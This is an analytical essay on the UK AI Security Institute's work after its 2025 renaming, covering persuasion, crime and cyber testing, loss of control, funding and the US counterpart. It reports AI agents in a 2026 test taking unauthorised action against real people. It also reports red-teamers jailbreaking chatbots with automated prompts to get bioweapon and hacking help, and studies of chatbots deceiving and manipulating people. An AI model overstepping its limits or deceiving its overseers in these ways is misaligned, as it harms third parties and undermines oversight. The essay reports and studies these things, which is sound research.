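Kyle also raised loss of control, although not by that name. He cited the international report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. The press release had left the subject out. Based on the announcement, Meyer (2025) wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok". Kyle's letter contradicts that reading, and UK AISI continued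 to research the risk.

### Comparison with the founding mandate

Societal harms, one of the four testing priorities of 2023, included bias, manipulation, psychological harm and effects on democracy. In the February texts, Kyle explicitly dropped bias and did not mention the other three.

| Subject | Testing priorities of 2023 | Texts of February 2025 | UK AISI's published work since |
|---|---|---|---|
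| Bias and discrimination | Named | Disowned | Not among its research areas |
| Freedom of speech | Not named | Disowned | Not among its research areas |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Named under both misuse and societal harms | Not mentioned | Several large studies |
| Psychological effects | Named | Not mentioned | Studies of emotional reliance |
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyber attack | Named | Named | Continued |
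| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named, though cyber crime was | Named | A new team, a fraud study and a safety protocol |
| Loss of control | Named | In the letter and statement only | Continued |

Bias had also appeared elsewhere in the founding paper. The UK government had suggested that the institute might build tools for finding bias in training data and research ways to reduce the "filter bubble" effects of personalised assistants. No testing priority had concerned freedom of speech, however, so Kyle was declining work that nobody had assigned to the institute. But opponents of AI safety work in Washington were calling efforts against bias a form of censorship, which gave a minister who wanted to be heard there a reason to mention freedom of speech.

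### Why the government did it

Ministers explained the renaming mostly in terms of economic growth. Kyle called it the "logical next step" in an approach that would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy", reasoning that a stronger institute raises public confidence and that confident people use more AI. The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its Claude models could improve public services. But the Conservative ministers of 2023 had already argued that safety research would "pave the way for increased adoption" of AI, and they had seen no need to disown any area of work. Wanting growth is also no particular reason to stop studying bias, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, thought it was a reason to continue. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that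 inaction could turn the public against AI.

Others linked the renaming to the AI Action Summit, which had ended in Paris a few days earlier. Britain and the United States had refused to sign the summit's closing declaration. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that the British government complained of too little "practical clarity" on global governance and of unanswered questions about national security. Both the refusal and the renaming favoured security over a broad social agenda. Still, officials are unlikely to have arranged a Home Office team and a partnership with a defence laboratory in three days, so the summit may have affected the tone of the announcement more than its substance.

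Meyer's explanation was that Britain was "falling into lockstep" with Donald Trump. He cited the repeal of Biden's AI order and Vance's speech in Paris. Kyle's compliment to American companies and his promise to share the institute's research with allies fit this account. In May 2025 UK AISI listed the US government among the main audiences for its findings, so it had something to lose if US officials came to see it as a censor. However, the evidence is circumstantial, and some of it counts against this account. A minister who wanted only to please Vance had no need to tell Parliament that AI systems might themselves become dangerous. Relations with Washington explain the sentence about bias and free speech better than the other accounts do, but explain little else in the announcement.

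The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its "focus from the start has been on security". This fairly describes the tests that UK AISI had published with its American partner, none of which measured bias, but it poorly describes what ministers had asked the institute to study and what it had offered to fund. His claim has some support from before the Bletchley summit, when ministers acknowledged misinformation, bias and job losses in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* but considered them best left to existing international and domestic processes. That passage concerned only the summit's agenda, though, and the same ministers soon afterwards gave the institute societal harms as a priority. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute, describing its approach to testing, cited a government paper that made societal impacts one of three key risk areas. In October 2024 it invited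 applications for grants of up to £200,000 for research on "systemic" safety. Meyer reported that it had sought proposals on the manipulation of public opinion and on bias in transport and emergency services.

Kyle gave two more reasons in his letter. He wrote that the change matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but cited no survey or other evidence. He also wrote that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. If he acted because of that rise, the renaming was partly an ordinary response to new test results, which his own institute was producing.

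### The critics and the government's answer

Birtwistle was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope, and said it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with the harms the institute had been meant to study. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He worried that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, the largest internet platforms would decide the matter in private.

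Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, objected instead that the partnership with the defence laboratory showed the government turning towards the use of frontier models in defence. She argued that such models have cyber vulnerabilities and that adversaries can extract the sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed signs that UK AISI might investigate these dangers but feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear the systems for use too early, and she wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. The announcement was an example of her last concern, since it presented both the government's commercial agreement with Anthropic and the body that tests Anthropic's models. A different part of the department, the Sovereign AI unit, had negotiated the agreement, but both it and UK AISI answered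 to Kyle.

When Meyer's article appeared, the government had not answered his question about who would now monitor bias. Kyle answered it in his letter ten days later. He wrote that his department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of technical and social remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which promotes safe and responsible adoption across the economy. This answers the charge that the government had stopped caring about bias, but not Birtwistle's narrower complaint, because neither programme, as Kyle described it, would examine frontier models for bias as planned in the founding paper. Kyle's answer also depended on his department continuing this work, and Andy Burnham dissolved the department 17 months later.

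### Societal research under other labels

The subjects that Kyle had not mentioned fared better than bias, which he had ruled out. In May 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* listed six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (chiefly chemistry and biology), autonomous systems, criminal misuse, "societal resilience" and "human influence". Bias and discrimination were not on the list. UK AISI described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, so it had added a social research programme within three months of an announcement that critics thought would end such work.

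The institute chose research areas by their potential for severe and widespread harm and for threats to national security, and its researchers explained their work on society in the same terms. They argued that AI systems able to manipulate large groups of people could cause "large-scale social instability". In one experiment, a detective questions a target by text to work out the target's gender, while the target either lies or tells the truth. Either player can be a person or a chatbot. The game was meant to measure how well a chatbot reads and deceives people. The researchers called such skills "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control", which added a reason to study manipulation besides misuse and societal harms.

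The societal resilience team had a wider brief. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, from the summer of 2025, lists the team's four priorities: overreliance on AI in critical systems such as energy grids, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and crime, and instability in financial markets. It also mentions chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm, and schools struggling with tools that undermine learning. Few of these fit the ordinary meaning of security, and the team was offering outside researchers money through a Challenge Fund to study them. The older grant scheme also survived, and made awards to 20 projects in April 2025, according to the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. That list has at least four posts labelled "human influence" since the renaming, and only one from before it. The later posts cover chatbots and voters, persuasion, flattery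 by chatbots, and whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. In February 2026 the institute also reported a pilot study, done alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises productivity in common office tasks.

By December 2025 the institute was again using its old term, "societal impacts", which was the subject of a chapter in its first public review of two years of testing, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A summary by the industry association techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, lists the main findings on politics. Models become more persuasive with size and with further training aimed at persuasion, but the changes that make them more persuasive also tend to make them less accurate. Even so, people who used a chatbot to look for political information may be no more likely to end up with false beliefs than people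 who searched the internet.

The work on emotional reliance is less settled. The AI Security Institute asked 2,028 people how often they used AI for companionship, emotional support or social contact. Its researchers also followed a Reddit forum for users of CharacterAI, a companion app, and found that negative posts jumped whenever the service failed, with some users describing symptoms of withdrawal. People who post there are probably among the most attached users, so the finding shows that dependence exists but not how common it is. Stronger evidence comes from studies that followed the same people over time, which Anna Gausen, a researcher at the institute, described in a talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*. She said that participants sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less, and that emotional conversations with AI brought no lasting psychological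 or social benefit. She also said that people became most attached to chatbots that were moderately relationship-seeking, and that her team's studies had included nearly 100,000 people.

### The persuasion experiments

UK AISI and the University of Oxford ran the most direct test of whether AI can persuade better than skilled people. They released a preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in June 2026 and later revised it to add a follow-up. It describes four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

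The first three experiments measured opinions. Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned persuader, then rated the position again. Participants were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by giving information.

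The researchers sought out people who might win. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the best tenth. They recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The researchers also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best performers could win £1,000.

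| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion against the control group, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters is calculated from the AI models in their own experiment. Calculated the same way, it was 6.0 points before coaching. In coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their one-point gain could have been due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the average for AI.

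The AI models' lead over the coached debaters vanished, with a difference of 0.0 points, when the researchers held the models to human length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the unconstrained models wrote 294 words almost at once. The constrained models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unconstrained ones. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims closely predicted the size of the effect, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was saying something false.

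In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. On average, participants who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

Most of the change did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 from the opinion experiments replied, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Unlike the experiments, the follow-up was not registered in advance. The participants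 were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, with copying and pasting disabled, and a friend or a doctor might do better than these persuaders. The result is stronger evidence about single written conversations between strangers than about elections, where people hear from many sides over months.

Five of the study's eight authors work at UK AISI, which funded it. Christopher Summerfield, the scientist hired to lead the institute's societal research, supervised the study. He had kept a research programme on political opinion going there even though the responsible minister had publicly dropped bias and free speech from the institute's work. The theories and the rule about national security all predicted that work on societal harms would be dropped, but Britain dropped only the part about bias. One plausible reason is that a senior scientist had a professional stake in the subject.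 Another is that persuasion was easy to describe as a threat. The paper mentions scams, disinformation and AI systems that might talk their human overseers into bad decisions.

The researchers released their data and 24 example conversations but withheld the other transcripts under an institute policy. They explained that transcripts often contain personal data and, with their results attached, could help someone train a more persuasive model.

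### Work on crime

The criminal misuse team was the one new unit in the Munich announcement, and it started slowly. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that the institute was advertising for someone to lead it in July, almost five months after Kyle launched it. Some testing had begun by then. UK AISI had written a large set of requests for help with crime with other government bodies, such as how to embezzle from an employer without detection, and had used an AI model to grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that these tests used only text and a single question at a time, and that they measured whether a model would answer, not how useful its answer was.

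Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, tried to measure that value. They worked with police and policy experts to write scripts for three crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and frauds in which a criminal impersonates a chief executive. Each script has 12 questions, two for each stage of the crime from planning to evading detection and expanding the operation. Each script also has two versions, one that states the criminal purpose openly and one that hides it behind an innocent purpose, such as preparing a security talk. They ran the scripts on 14 models, producing 20,088 test results, and had another model grade the answers from 1 to 6. A grade of 2 meant generic material or roughly what a web search would find, and a 4 meant something ready to use or detailed practical guidance.

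Most answers were of little use to a criminal. For supplying usable materials, 88.5 per cent of answers scored 2 or lower and 5.6 per cent scored 4 or higher. For giving better information than a search, the figures were 67.5 and 7.5 per cent. The choice of model affected the results most. Two freely downloadable models, which other people had retrained to remove their safeguards, gave ready-to-use materials or better in 22.5 per cent of answers. Requests framed as innocent got more help than openly criminal ones. Mai and colleagues concluded that text models give criminals relatively little help unless the criminals work hard to get round the safeguards.

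That conclusion is narrower than it sounds. The researchers used only simple tricks to defeat safeguards, and they relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would provide instead of having a group of people search. The grading model agreed with human experts less closely than the experts agreed with one another on whether materials were usable. The study also covered only written answers. It therefore did not test realistic fake audio and video, or AI agents that can run a fraud without supervision, which the team had named among its main concerns in the AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*

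The institute's work on child sexual abuse has gone beyond measurement. British law forbids anyone to create or possess child sexual abuse images, so developers could not lawfully check whether their own models would produce them. In November 2025 ministers announced legislation to let authorised organisations run these checks under strict conditions (UK government, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). UK AISI helped shape the legislation and committed to working with the Home Office on safeguards for the testing. A month later it published a safety protocol with Thorn, a child-protection organisation, for companies that build or host AI models. The AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* cites a count by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, of 3,512 AI-made abuse images on one dark-web forum in a month.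 The institute expects offenders to keep using models that they can download and run privately, where a developer's checks before release cannot stop them. The protocol is voluntary, and the institute still lists reliable detection of abuse images in training data as an unsolved problem.

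## British work on loss of control and model testing since the renaming

Research on loss of control fits the ordinary meaning of "security" less well than any other work ministers gave UK AISI in 2023, except the work on bias, which Kyle had ruled out. People usually associate security with spies, terrorists and criminals, but in loss of control the danger comes from the AI system itself. If the new name had limited the institute to threats from hostile people, this research would have ended or become marginal.

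### Loss of control

Peter Kyle, the minister who chose the new name, still described loss of control as one of the institute's concerns. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that its scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control", directly after mentioning weapons and cyber attacks. He also rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" in that speech, so he evidently thought that an optimist about AI could still fund such research.

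UK AISI's joint tests of 2024 had measured skills, such as software engineering, that an AI system would need to escape supervision. After the renaming, the institute also paid for work on remedies. In July 2025 the government launched the Alignment Project, a fund through which UK AISI and partners including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Canada's AI safety institute support outside research on alignment. The fund began with £15 million, while the institute's earlier grants for "systemic" safety had totalled at most £4 million. Some of the institute's admirers, such as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, advise against turning it into a research funder, because its technical staff are its most important asset and it could easily overstretch them.

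In October 2026, UK AISI's homepage still listed "safeguards, alignment, and control" among the institute's research aims. Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intended, and control means limiting the damage it could do if it pursued other goals.

In July 2026 the institute's own testing produced a small example of what these researchers worry about. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a cyber security challenge for AI agents 122 times across several models. The agents had access to the open internet, and the testers had switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what had happened. The agents overstepped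 their limits while working on a task that people had given them but, as far as the institute reported, did not resist being stopped, so the incident shows only part of what loss of control means.

In November, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, gave a much broader warning in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, this had brought "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, a lot closer in recent months. The directors believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence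 that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham read out their conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and made human control of AI the main goal of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

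Most commentators collected in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* believe the scientists persuaded the prime minister, rather than being given his permission to speak. The Financial Times thought AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July. Tom Ough of UnHerd wrote that it had taken the letter and a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get him worried about it. A less receptive prime minister could have kept the letter private, so Burnham deserves some credit for its publication, but not for the research, because UK AISI had been working on loss of control for 21 months under its new name before a prime minister took up the subject.

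### Cyber attack

In the 2024 joint tests, UK AISI scored models by the share of its cyber tasks they solved. Since then, the institute has measured progress by the length of the tasks models can finish without help. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, it first found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models released after that improved even faster.

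The institute then needed harder tests, so it spent five months building one called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, helped to review the network's defences. The testers did not plant a route for an attacker to find. They gave each model a starting point and one objective, to gain administrative control of the network's research section, and left it to find its own route.

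Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the range's objective in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen before. The institute said the results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

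The result calls for caution because the testers had disabled the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network. A protective feature of Windows was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the newest security updates. A mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The simulated company was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he still advised organisations to review their risk assessments. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more robust than the absolute result, because the older model faced the same test and made no progress.

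Kyle had told the institute to test models wherever they came from, open or closed. In this field, it has compared the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

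UK AISI's website lists the July incident under a single heading, "Cyber & Autonomous Systems". The grouping makes sense because a test of whether a model can break into a network on its own also tests what it could do if it escaped its operators' control. Because of this overlap, a minister who wanted cyber testing and had no interest in loss of control would still have funded a good deal of research on both.

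### Chemical and biological weapons

UK AISI tested models for biological misuse in 2024 but withheld its findings from the joint reports. A May 2026 New York Times profile, which The Indian Express ran as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, describes a more recent test. Four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot for help making a biological weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave detailed instructions. The Times agreed not to name the chatbot.

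The team that does this, led by the computer scientist Xander Davies, reports the flaws it finds to the developers, who try to fix them and report back. It had also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. These results concern whether safeguards hold, and most safeguards had already failed in the 2024 test of Claude. How much the instructions would help someone with no laboratory training is a harder question, which these results do not answer and about which the institute has said least in public.

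In the October 2026 Budget, ministers put £165 million into a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, more than they added to UK AISI's funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) assigns £100 million of it to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats. The rest is for surveillance and medical countermeasures. The lab's work overlaps little with that of the institute, which tests the models themselves. But OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, so the government now accepts large gifts in kind from two companies whose products it tests. The critics who in 2025 wanted evaluators insulated from industry would presumably object to this too.

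### Access to models before release

Pre-deployment testing continued after the renaming. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because the model could find and exploit security flaws. For a time, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to have received Mythos for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement.

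The institute's access to new models was insecure. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, the Financial Times reported in early September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the two still worked closely together and that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its release. In a letter published that month, UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, Mythos 5.1. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their reviews.

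Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the others, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Accounts differ over how much access the institute had lost. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration blocked access for every testing body outside the United States. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

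This interruption followed from a weakness the institute has had since 2023, when it began with voluntary agreements and no power to demand a model. Neither the renaming nor any British minister caused the interruption. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give the institute that power. Even then, a British law would have limited reach over an American company that had decided, or had been told, not to release a model abroad.

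### What the institute publishes

UK AISI has published a wider range of documents since the renaming. The joint reports of 2024 each covered one model, and the institute has since added its public review of two years of testing, the incident report, the comparisons of open and closed models, and a letter to the prime minister. Companies also publish some of its findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July 2026 that two recent safety documents, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, each listed multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found. A company chooses what goes into its own document, so this route is less independent than the institute's website.

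The incident report is the most useful evidence on whether embarrassing material gets published. The institute released it on 4 August, a week after discovering that it had failed to keep its own agents away from real people. Cyber testing had been one of its strengths, and it had reason to fear that companies would become more reluctant to hand over their models. The directors' letter is weaker evidence because Burnham chose to publish it, although its message was awkward for a government that promotes AI as a source of growth.

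The institute still withholds some material, including the transcripts of the persuasion experiments, for reasons scientists would recognise. Outsiders cannot count the studies it never publishes, so its secret work could be growing even as its list of publications grows.

### Foreign partners

In 2024 UK AISI tested models jointly with the American institute and with Singapore's. Its later agreements are mainly about sharing methods and people. In September 2025 Britain and the United States promised to strengthen the partnership between their bodies by working on measurement and standards, studying the most advanced models and exchanging staff. A year later the White House was asking companies to withhold their models from British testers.

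Cooperation with other countries ran more smoothly. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to share information on what frontier models can do, study emerging risks together and allow for staff exchanges (DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*). Australia's body is still called a safety institute, but the network through which such bodies cooperate has been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Several foreign institutes also use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, so British methods spread even without formal agreements.

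In November 2026 the prime minister, Burnham, offered the institute's expertise to other countries and said it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. This was a substantial addition to the institute's role, because ministers in 2023 had given it only a supporting part in standards. Burnham wanted something to bring to an international negotiation.

### Money, staff and the October 2026 Budget

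The institute's funding has grown under its new name. Mint reports £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million, which are consistent if the £240 million covers between three and four years. The New York Times put total government backing at £360 million by May 2026. The American centre's annual allocation is about one-eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

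The Budget of October 2026 added £120 million to the institute's funding. HM Treasury said the money was for testing new systems, doing research and developing technical standards, but did not say how many years it would cover. Spread over three years, it would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60 per cent. The Chancellor, John Healey, also funded several other bodies with related tasks, one of which may take over some of the institute's work.

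| Recipient | New money | Task |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Using AI to detect and monitor biological threats |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, at the NCSC | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in infrastructure and across the economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Developing AI agents for cyber defence |
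| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigating and responding to incidents with rogue AI agents |

The National Agentic Security Unit is the one closest to loss of control. Professional Security's report on the Budget described the unit's purpose and its £40 million but did not identify who would run it. About two weeks earlier, Narayan had given UK AISI, the NCSC and the culture department (which now also handles digital matters) the job of planning responses to such incidents. The new unit could therefore take over a task that the institute had only just acquired. It would be less likely to replace the institute's research, because investigating an agent that has already broken into something is different from predicting which models will do so. A unit inside the NCSC or the police would probably treat each case as a crime or an intrusion, while one inside UK AISI could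 feed its findings back into tests. Until ministers decide where to put the unit, it will be unclear whether the Budget strengthened the institute's role in work on loss of control or began to divide that work between bodies.

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the institute had roughly 100 employees in total. That October the institute claimed on its homepage to have over 100 technical staff, but this figure may be out of date because the page still placed the institute in the science department, which no longer existed. On either count the technical team had grown several times over from the 23 researchers of early 2024, though some of that growth came before the renaming.

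### The security services

In the autumn of 2025, Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont had become the institute's interim director. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency that includes the NCSC. Transformer wrote that his arrival appeared "to cement AISI's focus on national security" and would probably strengthen its partnerships with the intelligence agencies. The institute confirmed the appointment only after Transformer asked about it.

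Such ties were not new. Kyle had announced several with the renaming, including one with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, and some of the institute's staff came from the intelligence agencies. The public record does not suggest that Beaumont's appointment narrowed the research or made the institute more secretive. After he took over, UK AISI published its review of two years of testing, with a chapter on societal impacts, and a pilot study of office productivity, a subject with little connection to intelligence work. It published its Mythos findings within a week. By November 2026 the directors were de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the institute's most alarming public statement on loss of control.

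Security agencies now regularly take part in the work the institute does publish. The NCSC reviewed the defences of Zero Energy before the test and published its own commentary on the results. Its involvement may have made the public account more sober, since Haigh spent part of his commentary on what the test did not prove. The partnership may also shift the institute's effort towards cyber attack and away from subjects that do not interest the NCSC, but the pace of progress in the institute's own cyber tests could explain that emphasis equally well.

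More recently, MI5, the domestic security service, has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre that draws on expertise from UK AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, according to an Arabic-language report, Sada El-Balad's *British Intelligence Will Play a Key Role in Confronting AI Threats*. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said the centre's purpose was to separate hype from real danger, and that ministers would decide how to respond. He also wanted departments to stop issuing conflicting assessments. McCallum did not announce any requirement for UK AISI to pass its judgements on AI threats through the centre before publishing them, and the institute's directors still write to the prime minister directly. Such a requirement would give the security services an influence over the institute's reporting that Beaumont's appointment never gave them.

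### Changes of minister

Since the renaming, responsibility for the institute has passed from Kyle to Liz Kendall, who replaced him in September 2025, and then to Narayan, who had been the junior minister in charge of it under Kendall. Burnham removed Kendall when he took office on 20 July 2026 and made Narayan the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Narayan works across the Cabinet Office, where the institute now sits, and the enlarged business department.

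Some of the institute's leaders moved up at the same time. Its technology chief, Jade Leung, became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and split her time between the two jobs (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025)). In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, now leads the taskforce, which is responsible for the government's overall AI strategy, including growth (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026)). These appointments give the institute's scientists an unusual route to ministers, and make some of its senior figures responsible for both promoting AI and finding its dangers.

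The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, responded to the reorganisation by warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, and Matt Clifford, a former government AI adviser, called the abolition of the science department "a big mistake" (Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*).

These ministers gave the institute more tasks, such as planning for incidents, writing international standards and advising other governments, and did not change its research aims. None of them announced, as Kyle had, what it would not study. There has been no new founding document. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like the institute to help private testing firms become trusted suppliers, but acknowledge that this would go beyond its present remit and need "a conscious political decision".

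## The American renaming of June 2025, and the functions it dropped or reversed

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Donald Trump, who had promised to undo his predecessor's AI policy, had taken office four and a half months earlier. Part of the change in the institute's work came before the new name. It had already lost its director and the executive order behind its duties, and NIST had reportedly rewritten its agreements with outside researchers.

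### January to May 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda, on subjects ranging from voting access to Arctic oil leasing. In giving his reasons, Trump attacked diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, but did not mention AI. He did not name or close the institute. He told two White House officials to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate", so the institute could carry on unless someone decided otherwise.

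The institute also had duties under Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, which is not on Trump's list. According to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), Biden directed the Commerce Department, acting through the institute, to set up voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before their release. Trump ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda, with recommendations due within 45 days, but did not revoke this one that day.

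Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February, a year after her appointment. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she announced her departure on LinkedIn and that her leaving made the institute's direction under Trump uncertain.

Days later Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation to the Paris AI summit without any of the institute's technical staff. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) relied on three anonymous sources, two close to the planning. The administration had cancelled trips for Commerce and Homeland Security officials generally and sent people from the White House science office instead. That looks more like centralisation in Moe's sense than hostility to one small office.

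Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported on 19 February that NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently, which would gut both the institute and the agency's programme for the semiconductor industry. The government's cost-cutting team, known as DOGE, was dismissing such employees across the federal government, and they made up most of the institute. By the end of May, Axios reported that the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts. It may have helped that Lutnick, who had just become Commerce Secretary when the first reports appeared, had praised NIST's scientists and their AI work at his confirmation hearing, as Fortune pointed out.

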